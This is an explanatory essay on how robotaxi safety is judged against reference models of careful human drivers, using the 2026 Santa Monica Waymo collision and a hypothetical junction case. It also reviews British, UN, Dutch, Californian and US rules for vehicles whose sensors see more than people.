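Engineers usually judge how well a robotaxi handles risk by comparing it with a careful human driver. They make this comparison with a behaviour reference model, a formal model of a driver that they can put in the automated car's place. The result depends on how soon the model driver responds, how hard it brakes and what information about its surroundings the engineers give it.

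### How the comparison works

Engineers begin with a recorded conflict, such as a car cutting in sharply ahead of another. They use video and radar to reconstruct both vehicles' positions and speeds. They then remove the real driver's evasive braking, so the vehicle continues at a constant speed until the model driver brakes. The other car repeats its original movements whatever the model driver does. Engineers can then run the ADS through the same conflict and compare the outcomes.

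The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets international vehicle rules, includes two such models in Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane on highways. They help determine which crashes a careful driver could have prevented, and so which ones the ADS should avoid. They cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower vehicle, or the car ahead brakes unexpectedly. The model drivers can brake but not steer.

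### Three model drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, explain how both UNECE models handle a cut-in. In one of them, the Careful and Competent Driver Model (CCDM), the simulated driver ignores a car in the next lane as long as it stays within 0.375 m of the middle of that lane. Once the car drifts farther, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds. Braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

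Suppose the CCDM is travelling at 100 km/h and a car doing 72 km/h moves into its lane 30 m ahead. The gap closes at 7.8 m/s, so the time to collision is almost 4 seconds. The CCDM does nothing for nearly 2 seconds, until the gap is below 16 m, and then brakes hard enough to stop closing about 9 m behind the car. A person who braked at only 1.5 m/s² from the start would end up with about the same gap.

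The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) is closer to that second driver. It rates danger by degrees, from 0 to 1, instead of using fixed thresholds. It first checks whether the other car's sideways movement could bring it into the lane, then whether the distance between the two cars would be safe. If there could be a problem, it calculates two scores. The proactive score measures how far the situation departs from careful, defensive driving, and the critical score shows whether a crash is imminent. Olleja and colleagues report that while the critical score is zero, braking increases in proportion to the proactive score, up to 4 m/s², so a proactive score of 0.5 produces braking of 2 m/s². Once the critical score is above zero, the model driver can brake at up to 6 m/s².

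Other models can fill the same role. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) includes an RSS-based model that brakes as soon as another vehicle is too close both lengthwise and sideways.

Waymo's own model is NIEON, named for a driver who is non-impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. Unlike the CCDM, NIEON has no single reaction time. The modelled driver begins to respond some time after the situation departs from what a driver would expect, and sooner if the evidence appears suddenly. Waymo's researchers based the timing and the braking on data from human drivers.

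In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested the company's software and NIEON, its model of a sober driver who is looking in the right direction, on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%. They estimated that NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%. A driver who matched the model would therefore have achieved most of the software's improvement. Waymo developed both the benchmark and the software, and it has changed its sensors and software since.

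Waymo has since driven far enough to compare crash rates directly. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, its chief safety officer, Peña (2026), reported nearly 200 million driverless miles, with a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had in the same conditions, and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving a pedestrian. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that by November Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. These figures come from real driving rather than simulation, but they compare Waymo's cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A careful driver is a harder benchmark, and Waymo still defends its cars after individual crashes by comparing them with a model of a careful driver.

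### Testing the models on real near-crashes

A reference model is useful only if it behaves like the driver it represents. Olleja and colleagues tested the two UNECE models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each near-crash, another car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response.

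| Model's response compared with the volunteer's | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| **Braked earlier** | 7 | 28 |
| **Braked later, no crash** | 24 | 10 |
| **Braked later and crashed** | 3 | 0 |
| **Did not brake** | 4 | 0 |

The CCDM usually braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three situations where they had avoided a crash. The FSM usually braked earlier, often much earlier, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the CCDM is not as competent and careful as its name suggests, while the FSM seems overly careful. They recommend substantial improvements to both models before regulators rely on either.

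If the model driver responds too late, the test counts some crashes as unpreventable that a careful person would have avoided, and an ADS can pass without avoiding them. If the model driver responds too early, an ADS that copies it will brake for cars that are only drifting within their lane, which may surprise the driver behind.

Using only near-crashes favours the volunteers, because a driver who reacted too late would have crashed. The three crashes therefore don't show that the CCDM is worse than a typical driver, who would presumably have hit some of these cars too. The researchers also left out distracted drivers and those who swerved. They dropped 11 more events because part of the other car was hidden or the video was too poor, so the test shows almost nothing about how the models handle occlusion.

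Newer models are meant to represent a wider range of drivers. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) describes models from the European project BERTHA that are meant to reflect how driving varies with personal preferences, culture and perceived risk. These models may make simulated traffic more realistic, but someone still has to choose which of these drivers an ADS should match.

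### Whose view does the model driver get?

When the automated car can see more than a person could, engineers must decide whether the model driver gets the human's view or the machine's. A reconstruction contains the position of every vehicle, so a model driver will respond to things hidden behind a parked car unless the engineers prevent it.

Suppose a car is approaching the junction from the left at 50 km/h. The robotaxi's roof lidar sees over the parked car and detects the approaching car when it is 60 m away, a little over 4 seconds before it arrives. A person in the driver's seat would first see it at 15 m, about 1.1 seconds before it arrives. A software fault makes the robotaxi pull out anyway, and the cars collide.

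If the model driver can see only what a human could see and takes one second to respond, it has almost no time left to brake. The crash therefore counts as unpreventable, and the robotaxi passes even though its software did not respond to a car that its sensors had tracked for three seconds. This standard is lenient for a system whose main advantage is its sensors.

If the model driver is given the machine's view, it has more than 4 seconds and waits. The crash counts as preventable, which seems right in this case. But such a driver can see over parked cars and in every direction at once, which no person can. The standard would also rise with every sensor a company added. Two robotaxis could cause identical crashes and get different verdicts because one had a better lidar, and a manufacturer could make the test easier by fitting worse equipment.

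NIEON lies between the two. Even if the driver it models sees only what is visible from the driver's seat, that driver is always watching the conflict, whereas a real driver at the junction has to look both ways and may be facing the wrong way when the car appears.

When the model driver takes over matters just as much. A careful person at this junction would have edged forward, and might have stopped with only the bonnet in the lane. If the engineers hand over control after the robotaxi has pulled out, the model driver has to deal with the result of a decision that a careful person would not have made. The comparison then measures only how well each driver gets out of the situation, not how the car got into it.

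A reference model can also represent another road user. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) describes road tests that used the FSM to judge how difficult a lane change was for the driver already in the target lane. At the junction, engineers could use a model of the cyclist, limited to the cyclist's view, to check whether an immediate turn would give the cyclist enough time to brake. Real people may respond differently from the model. For example, drivers are known to accept smaller safety margins for a while after a lane change.

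It would make sense to run the comparison with both views. The human's view shows whether the robotaxi did at least as well as a careful person would have, and the machine's view shows whether it made proper use of what its sensors detected.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which gives the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

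At about 8:30 a.m., during the school's morning drop-off, the Waymo let a passenger out at a stop sign in front of the school, then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody aboard. In the opposite lane of 24th Street, five vehicles were queuing for another stop sign at the junction the Waymo had just left. The child got out of the last vehicle, on the side away from the Waymo, moved towards the front of that vehicle, and ran across the street through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

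The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit the child near its front right headlight. The child had come from the left, so they had already crossed most of the car's width. The child fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

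Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Waymo said the difference demonstrated its technology's "material safety benefit". It did not name the model, but critics have assumed it is NIEON or something similar.

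If the model is right, the difference is important, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. However, the benefit came from responding quickly and probably owed little to a perception gap. A Suburban is nearly as tall as a robotaxi's roof lidar, so the robotaxi, much like a human driver, would have had little or no view over it.

Two federal investigations followed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened one on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

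The NTSB is investigating separately and intends to issue safety recommendations, but it has not announced a probable cause. NHTSA's investigation also appears to be open. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal dated 9 November 2026, mentioned it without giving an outcome. The report mainly covered a new NHTSA inquiry into whether Waymo had fixed a fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses.

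Whether the car was speeding before the crash is disputed. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. This is possible, but the car had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. At a gentle acceleration of around 1 m/s², it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph after leaving the slower zone. The car's logs should show how fast it was going in that zone.

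### Would a careful driver already have slowed down?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo made the wrong comparison. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, points out that NIEON measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible, but not whether the driver should have been more cautious before that. Children and a crossing guard were nearby, and vehicles were standing in the road. A child appearing from between them was, in Koopman's words, "not an exotic, unexpected event". A careful and competent driver would have expected this and driven accordingly.

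Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful human driver might even have taken a different route. He also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, so safety depends on more than reaction speed.

This distinction matches one that researchers already make between "careful" and "competent" driving. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as being aware of risks in good time and "competent" as having excellent driving skills. Waymo's comparison mostly tests competence. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) finds the same problem in virtual tests generally, criticising them for concentrating on avoiding collisions and neglecting overall driving behaviour.

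Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the starting speed mattered. If the car and the modelled human both brake at 7 m/s², the human's impact speed of 14 mph, rather than the car's 6 mph, implies that the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later. If the car took 0.3 seconds to respond, then the human would have taken 0.6 seconds, and the child appeared about 5.9 m before the point of impact. The table gives the impact speed for other starting speeds if the child had appeared at the same distance.

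| Starting speed | Brakes after 0.3 s (robotaxi) | Brakes after 0.6 s (attentive human) |
|---|---|---|
| **25 mph** | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| **17 mph** | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| **15 mph** | stops in time | 10 mph |
| **12 mph** | stops in time | stops in time |

At 17 mph, the robotaxi's faster response makes a large difference, as Waymo claims. But at 15 mph, the robotaxi would have stopped before reaching the child, and at 12 mph the attentive human would have too. The robotaxi's result at 15 mph does not depend on the assumed response time or braking rate, because a car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop within the same braking distance from any speed below √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph.

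This supports Koopman's main point, because a human with slower reactions could have avoided the collision by driving only 5 mph slower. It doesn't prove that a careful driver would have gone that slowly. The earlier simulations of hidden pedestrians showed that most people pass parked vehicles too fast to stop for someone stepping out, and nobody has published data on how fast careful drivers go on this street at drop-off time.

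Waymo's defenders can also point out that 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit. In the table, an attentive person driving at the limit hits the child at full speed. Koopman had contrasted a careful person with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted speed limit, which doesn't describe this crash very well. But the car had just left a stop sign, so it may have been going slowly because it was still accelerating, rather than out of any caution about the school.

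Waymo's comparison answers the fair question of whether a person in the same place and at the same speed would have done better, which matters to anyone who suspects that the software reacted badly. The company's chief safety officer told senators that the car would have responded faster than "an always attentive human driver", according to The Washington Times (2026), and the physics makes this plausible. The comparison cannot show that the car was going at the right speed, because the model driver starts at the robotaxi's speed.

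More evidence could resolve much of this. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the child was doing before emerging. If a camera had recorded a door opening or feet moving beyond the queue, the car would have had an early warning, and judging it by what it could see would be stricter than judging it by what a human driver could see.

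### Good averages and careless driving

Waymo's overall safety record is far better than that of human drivers, but Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a good average cannot excuse negligent driving in a particular case. They define negligence as failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances.

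In Koopman and Widen's main example, an automated car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk while the car's owner is asleep. A human driver who did this would probably be found negligent, and neither 40 years of good driving nor having saved a thousand lives would be a defence. Courts decide guilt on the facts of the case, and a person's history affects at most the penalty. Koopman and Widen think the same should apply to a computer driver, with the manufacturer held responsible.

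Koopman and Widen also argue that averages can hide who gets hurt. Suppose automated cars halved road deaths, but everyone they killed was a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept that result. They therefore treat being safer than human drivers on average as necessary but not sufficient.

Their definition does not settle the junction case because it is unclear whether "the same circumstances" include the robotaxi's sensors. If they do, turning immediately is prudent when the lidar has shown that the lane is empty; otherwise, the turn looks negligent even when nobody is in danger.

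The best reply is that delaying automated cars can also cause harm. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay otherwise quite sympathetic to Koopman's standard, points out that every kilometre an automated car doesn't drive is one a person drives instead, perhaps drunk or exhausted. On Waymo's figures, its cars would have 10 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have 100. Even if careless driving caused all 10, taking the cars off the road until they were more careful would add 90. Koopman concedes in a reply to a reader that judging robotaxis crash by crash may not be optimal on purely utilitarian grounds, but he expects society to demand it.

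The reply works well against banning the cars, but Koopman and Widen's argument doesn't require a ban. A court can find a manufacturer negligent in one case while its cars keep driving, just as a hospital can be liable for one operation without closing. The harder problem is how companies would respond to such verdicts. Changing Lanes warns that if courts find after every crash that the car should have been more careful, companies may avoid complicated streets, even where their cars are safer than human drivers. Professional drivers disagree about how slowly to pass a row of parked cars, and it is easy to decide after a crash that the driver should have gone slower.

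The essay therefore proposes fixed rules for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as school zones during operating hours. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what a car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would commit not to treat a bad outcome as proof of fault.

Such rules need not delay deployment much. Driving at 12 mph instead of 17 mph past 100 m of queuing school traffic would add 5 to 6 seconds to a trip. A company could introduce the lower speed with a software update while its cars stayed in service, although the drivers behind them would be delayed too.

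## What regulators require of systems that perceive more than people

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself on public roads. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

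The government published a draft for consultation in June 2026. The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says that sensors may let these vehicles identify hazards earlier than people can. It adds that some of their driving "may look and feel different to a human", and that this may bring different risks in traffic shared with human drivers. The robotaxi's immediate turn at the junction is a good example. Whether the turn would be legal depends largely on how officials read the ten draft principles.

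### The draft principles

The third principle requires vehicles to proactively predict, detect and respond to both existing and potential hazards. A child who might be standing behind a parked van is a potential hazard even if no sensor has detected anyone. Koopman asked whether the car in the Santa Monica crash should have slowed down before the child appeared, and the principle seems to cover that question. The response must also be timely, which would count against a car that ignored something its lidar had already detected.

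Under the fifth principle, vehicles should behave predictably, which includes "behaving in a way other road users understand" and signalling intentions clearly. The seventh requires safe interaction with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. The first requires compliance with traffic laws and the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules.

The third and fifth principles can conflict when there is a perception gap. If the robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian whom the driver behind cannot see, it responds proactively to a hazard but may confuse that driver. The draft does not rank the principles. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to all of them, so whoever assesses the vehicle has to decide how to balance them.

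The principle could require other road users to understand only what the car is doing, or also why it is doing it. On the first reading, braking early and gently for a hidden pedestrian is predictable, because a driver who sees brake lights knows that the car ahead is slowing even without knowing why. On the second, almost any action based on hidden information would be unpredictable. The first reading seems more likely, because the principle goes on to mention communicating intentions but not reasons.

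The department considered a separate principle on explainability but left it out because it thought other parts of the regulatory system could deal with it better. The robotaxi would therefore get little or no credit under the principles themselves for having a screen that showed the passenger an empty lane.

### Three possible standards

The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend changes to the law. Their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), describes three possible safety standards and the 89 responses they received about them.

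| Standard | Responses in favour | A main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| **As safe as a competent and careful human driver** | 22 (25%) | The public will not accept less from a machine. |
| **As safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault** | 5 (6%) | It is easier to measure than careful driving. |
| **Safer than the average human driver** | 24 (27%) | Earlier deployment would save lives sooner. |
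| **A modified standard or another approach** | 38 (43%) | Various |

The average driver is a lenient benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. Mobileye still considered it a realistic goal, and the self-driving software company Five AI warned that a higher standard would deny the public the technology's benefits. But the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission pointed out that under an average-driver standard, regulators would have to accept occasional crashes by machines as normal, even though people are imprisoned for crashes of the same kind. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving.

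Some respondents considered all three standards too low. Transport for London wanted vehicles to be safer than a careful driver and to keep improving. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, proposed comparing automated vehicles with a competent person driving a car with the most advanced driver assistance available. This would narrow the perception gap between the automated vehicle and its benchmark, because the human's car would also have cameras and radar. The benchmark would rise as ordinary cars improved.

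The commissions left the choice to ministers because they saw it as a political judgement about acceptable risk. When the government later proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. The Act allows a higher standard, since it refers to safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The draft principles set the minimum at equivalence.

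The Department for Transport gives several reasons for this. Nobody had offered a defined, measurable version of a higher standard. The new United Nations rules also refer to a careful driver, so a stricter British test would add requirements for companies, slow down authorisation and delay the safety benefits. The department also expects that vehicles driving this carefully would already be safer than the average driver.

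Respondents who described a higher standard mentioned earlier detection of hazards, among other things. The department replied that many of the behaviours they listed were already part of careful and competent driving. This is true of anticipating hazards in general, but no human driver can see over a parked car from the driver's seat. Equivalence with human drivers therefore doesn't clearly require a company to give a car that ability, or to make full use of it once the car has it.

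### Why Britain chose to test behaviour

The British government decided to assess how automated vehicles behave rather than set a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, mainly because crash figures arrive too late. The transport secretary must decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has driven far on British roads, and early deployments will be too small to give statistically reliable results. Collision rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording them.

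A small trial can prove little about safety. Suppose that careful drivers have one injury crash per million miles. An equally safe automated fleet would have about a 37% chance of driving its first million miles without one. Over 3 million miles, that chance would fall to about 5%. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cite estimates that comparing death rates could take billions of miles of test driving.

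Assessors can observe behaviour from the first day. Britain's driving test and vehicle approval agencies have adapted the driving examiners' framework, initially to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes. The Department for Transport also expects the principles to help officials judge individual crashes after deployment and decide on penalties.

This choice affects how regulators would treat a perception gap. Under a test based on crash figures, how the robotaxi's turn looked would not matter as long as the fleet had few enough crashes. An assessor watching from inside the car has the passenger's view of the road, so they might mark the robotaxi down for poor observation when it had seen the whole lane, or pass it when it had produced a false clear and been lucky. They would also need the sensor log to judge the turn properly.

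### What the public workshops found

The government commissioned research on how the public understands the phrase "careful and competent". The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in urban Leicester, semi-urban Stirling and rural Norfolk. The researchers held separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers in each place. Participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert, discussed driving scenarios and sorted different kinds of safety evidence. They completed surveys before and after.

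| Survey answer | Before the workshops | After the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful and competent driving is a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles** | 38% | 73% |
| **The benchmark can apply to both human drivers and automated vehicles** | 55% | 89% |

The increase is large, but it came after the researchers explained that the standard was well above average driving, and they found that people accepted the standard only once this was clear. The participants were not representative of the population. Their later answers show how people may respond once the standard is explained, while their earlier answers are probably closer to what the public thinks on first hearing the phrase.

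Participants expected machines to do some things better than people. Urban drivers mentioned 360-degree vision and faster reactions, which some thought should let automated vehicles handle hazards better. Urban non-drivers expected a vehicle to respond correctly to an obscured road sign, although they would not expect this of a careful human. The researchers concluded that participants wanted such abilities in addition to careful and competent driving. A vehicle that only matched a human driver would therefore not meet some participants' expectations.

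Many participants also wanted familiar behaviour. Drivers' key expectations included considerate, human-like driving, and drivers in Stirling wanted a "human touch". A few people preferred obviously automated behaviour, so that they could tell machines from human drivers. Non-drivers in Leicester wanted the vehicle to explain to passengers what it was doing and to show that it had seen what was around it. The draft principles leave such explanations to other rules.

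A car that used its extra view only to be more cautious would satisfy many of these wishes, because it would see more than a person but otherwise drive like one. But participants also objected to excessive caution. Rural drivers worried that it would frustrate others on the road, and non-drivers in Stirling wanted automated vehicles to enter roundabouts and junctions without hesitating. The report records no discussion of a case like the junction example, where a machine's better vision would let it do something that looks careless.

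When presented with a road incident, participants rarely found enough mitigating circumstances to excuse it and thought that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. They also distrusted companies' own claims. After the workshops, 35 people chose independent certification or audits as the evidence they would trust most, while 16 chose real-world safety outcomes. A company that says its car had good reason for an alarming turn would probably need someone else to confirm it.

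The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a trade association for transport technology, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), calling it a strong and sensible foundation. The government does not appear to have published its response or a final statement of principles yet. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, discusses criteria for consenting to robotaxi services, including road danger, congestion and how vehicles interact with emergency services.

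### The United Nations regulation

An automated vehicle in Britain will need both authorisation and type approval, which checks the technical design. Britain plans to use the UNECE's new international rules for type approval. The UNECE adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two vehicle agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which Britain applies, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. The United Nations (2026) explained in a July notice that Regulation No. 185 takes effect, on a date set in its text, for every party to the 1958 agreement that hasn't objected or opted out. The Department for Transport had expected it to take effect in early 2027. Global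 Technical Regulation No. 26 applies in a country only if that country adopts it into its own law.

The regulation requires, "as a general concept", that an automated driving system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The system must also not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. This second requirement could cover a turn that startles a cyclist into swerving, even if the car correctly judged the lane to be clear.

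Regulators were still working out how to apply the careful-driver clause. In May 2026, Britain proposed explanatory text that would recognise methods based on a reference driver as well as those based on behaviour, according to *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Another proposed wording, also listed there, calls the careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and gives no single method preference. Manufacturers would have to explain the method they chose and allow for national differences.

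"Technology-neutral" could mean that the required level of safety is the same whatever sensors a car has. A car with a roof lidar could then reach that level by driving differently from a person. But a company could also cite the phrase to justify fitting excellent sensors and using them only well enough to match a human. The wording does not specify whether the comparison driver sees what a person would see or what the machine's sensors detect.

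### What a safety case must show

The UNECE requires manufacturers to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market, rather than meet a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this approach as a "safety case". Manufacturers also have to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after deployment.

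A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that others can check. At the junction, the company might claim that its robotaxi enters the main road only when any approaching vehicle is far enough away. It could argue that the roof lidar and the front corner sensors together cover the lane, and that the car edges forward when they do not. The evidence might include track tests with parked vehicles of different heights, simulated turns with a fast car approaching, and road data on how often the software wrongly judges a lane to be clear.

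This approach suits systems with better perception than people, because a company can get credit for information that a roadside observer would lack. The regulator can also look for gaps in the company's argument. If the company tested only with cars as the hidden hazard, the regulator could ask about a child on a small bicycle in the strip right behind the parked car. The argument would also be incomplete if the tests covered the empty lane but not the cyclist who expects the robotaxi to edge forward.

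The weakness is that much depends on the people who review the argument. A company knows its software far better than any regulator and chooses which evidence to present. Independent checks of the manufacturer's processes and test methods help, as does information gathered after the car is in service. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the regulation also requires vehicles to have a data storage system, which could supply the records needed to check a disputed turn.

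The rules on how a robotaxi must treat other road users are less settled, which matters for the cyclist at the junction. Drivers in busy traffic constantly make small adjustments for each other, so a rule that a robotaxi may never make anyone slow down could leave it waiting indefinitely. If the rule is too loose, the robotaxi can make the cyclist brake hard and still comply.

The UNECE's working group on automated driving will meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its agenda includes interactions with other road users and ways to assess a competent and careful driver.

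### The Netherlands, California and US federal policy

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more exact definition of a careful driver for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. According to the Department for Transport, the benchmark would be a person skilled enough to qualify for the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. The assessment compares the system's behaviour with such a driver's in several categories drawn from standards for human driving. This benchmark is easier to picture than "careful and competent", and it sets a high level of skill. But it doesn't address the perception gap, because such a driver can't see through a parked car any better than anyone else. It also doesn't apply to the junction, because these systems work only on motorways.

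California relies more on existing traffic law. When the state opened its roads to driverless deployment in 2018, it required manufacturers to certify that their cars were designed to obey the California Vehicle Code, except when breaking a rule was necessary for safety. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, allows police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a traffic violation. Officers base the notice on what they see, but the car's sensor data could help the manufacturer contest it.

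California's traffic laws mostly concern how a driver's actions affect others. After stopping at a stop sign, for example, a driver must give way to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard. A robotaxi that has found the lane empty complies with this rule when it proceeds, even if a person couldn't have seen the lane. But the state's basic speed law, which prohibits driving faster than is reasonable given the weather, visibility and traffic, doesn't specify whether visibility means a person's view or a sensor's.

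The US federal government regulates how vehicles are built and leaves most rules about driving to the states. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft UN rules, including whether they were feasible, whether they conflicted with American standards and how they might affect innovation.

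The United States, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain later endorsed the rules, a UNECE official told Xinhua. The endorsement did not in itself change American law. Each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the rules, and NHTSA notes that a country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing. American companies may prepare a UN safety case before the United States adopts any of the rules if they want to sell vehicles abroad.

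### Applying the rules to the junction

None of these rules directly addresses a car that turns at once because its sensors can see over an obstacle. The table shows how each would probably apply if the robotaxi's sensors had covered the whole lane and found it empty. For the California and US federal rules, it assumes a similar junction there.

| Rules | If the turn affects nobody | If the turn makes a cyclist brake hard |
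|---|---|---|
| **British draft principles** | Probably permitted, though an assessor could object that it is unpredictable | Probably contrary to the principles on predictability and safe interaction |
| **UN regulation** | Permitted if the safety case supports it | Probably not acceptable if the car could have foreseen it |
| **Dutch examiner-level test** | Not covered | Not covered |
| **California traffic law** | Permitted after a required stop | Probably a violation if the robotaxi should have given way |
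| **US federal rules** | No specific rule | No specific rule, but repeated cases could lead to a defect investigation |

The British answer is the least certain. An assessor could literally apply the theory-test advice to edge forward. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission note that breaking the Highway Code is not in itself a crime, although courts take it into account. Under the draft principles, self-driving vehicles would still have to follow the Code. How strictly an assessor reads its advice could therefore matter more for a robotaxi than for a person who occasionally departs from it.

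The rules are more consistent about the cyclist. Where they apply, the robotaxi may not make others take sudden action just because it perceives more. The difficult cases are milder, such as when the cyclist slows slightly and is annoyed but never in danger. Even two careful human drivers might disagree about whether to go in such cases.

### Does a human yardstick waste better sensors?

Some workshop participants thought a human benchmark was the wrong starting point. One rural non-driver said, "I don't think it should be based on humans". Others in the group compared automated systems with professions such as surgery and thought the systems should exceed human standards. In the Law Commissions' review, the accountancy firm KPMG also argued for holding machines to a higher standard, partly because machine learning could magnify an error in a way that would not happen with a person.

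A human benchmark sets a minimum, and a company can do better but has little reason to under the benchmark alone. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h at night towards an unlit cyclist who has stopped in the lane. A careful person would notice the cyclist from 30 m away, but the robotaxi's lidar detects them from 100 m. With a one-second response time, the car must brake at about 1.1 m/s² to stop in time if it responds at 100 m, or about 6 m/s² if it waits until 30 m.

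Both responses avoid the cyclist, and both could pass as equivalent to a careful driver's. But the late one needs hard braking, leaves almost no margin on a wet road and could cause a crash with the car behind. A regulator that required only human equivalence would miss this difference. The British requirement for a "timely" response may cover it if assessors measure timeliness from when the system detected the cyclist, rather than from when a person would have.

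Supporters of the human standard can reply that regulators need a standard they can use now. Examiners already know how to assess human driving, while nobody has defined what "better than careful" would mean in practice. People can also picture a careful driver, which helps them judge whether the rules are strict enough. And if the standard depended on each car's own sensors, a company could make the test easier by fitting a worse lidar. A reference model that is given the machine's view has the same problem.

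This reply is persuasive on testing but weaker on public understanding. Workshop participants could easily list what careful drivers do, but they disagreed widely about how high a standard that implied. In Stirling, some non-drivers thought only the top 5% of drivers would meet the benchmark, while another thought half did. One driver there complained of "15 different opinions about what it means".

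Regulators could answer much of the objection by keeping the human benchmark as a minimum for every vehicle and also requiring the safety case to show that the software makes reasonable use of whatever its sensors detect. The robotaxi that waited until the last moment to brake for the unlit cyclist would then fail, even if it had done as well as a careful human driver. Companies would still have some incentive to fit cheaper sensors, but they could not go below the human minimum.

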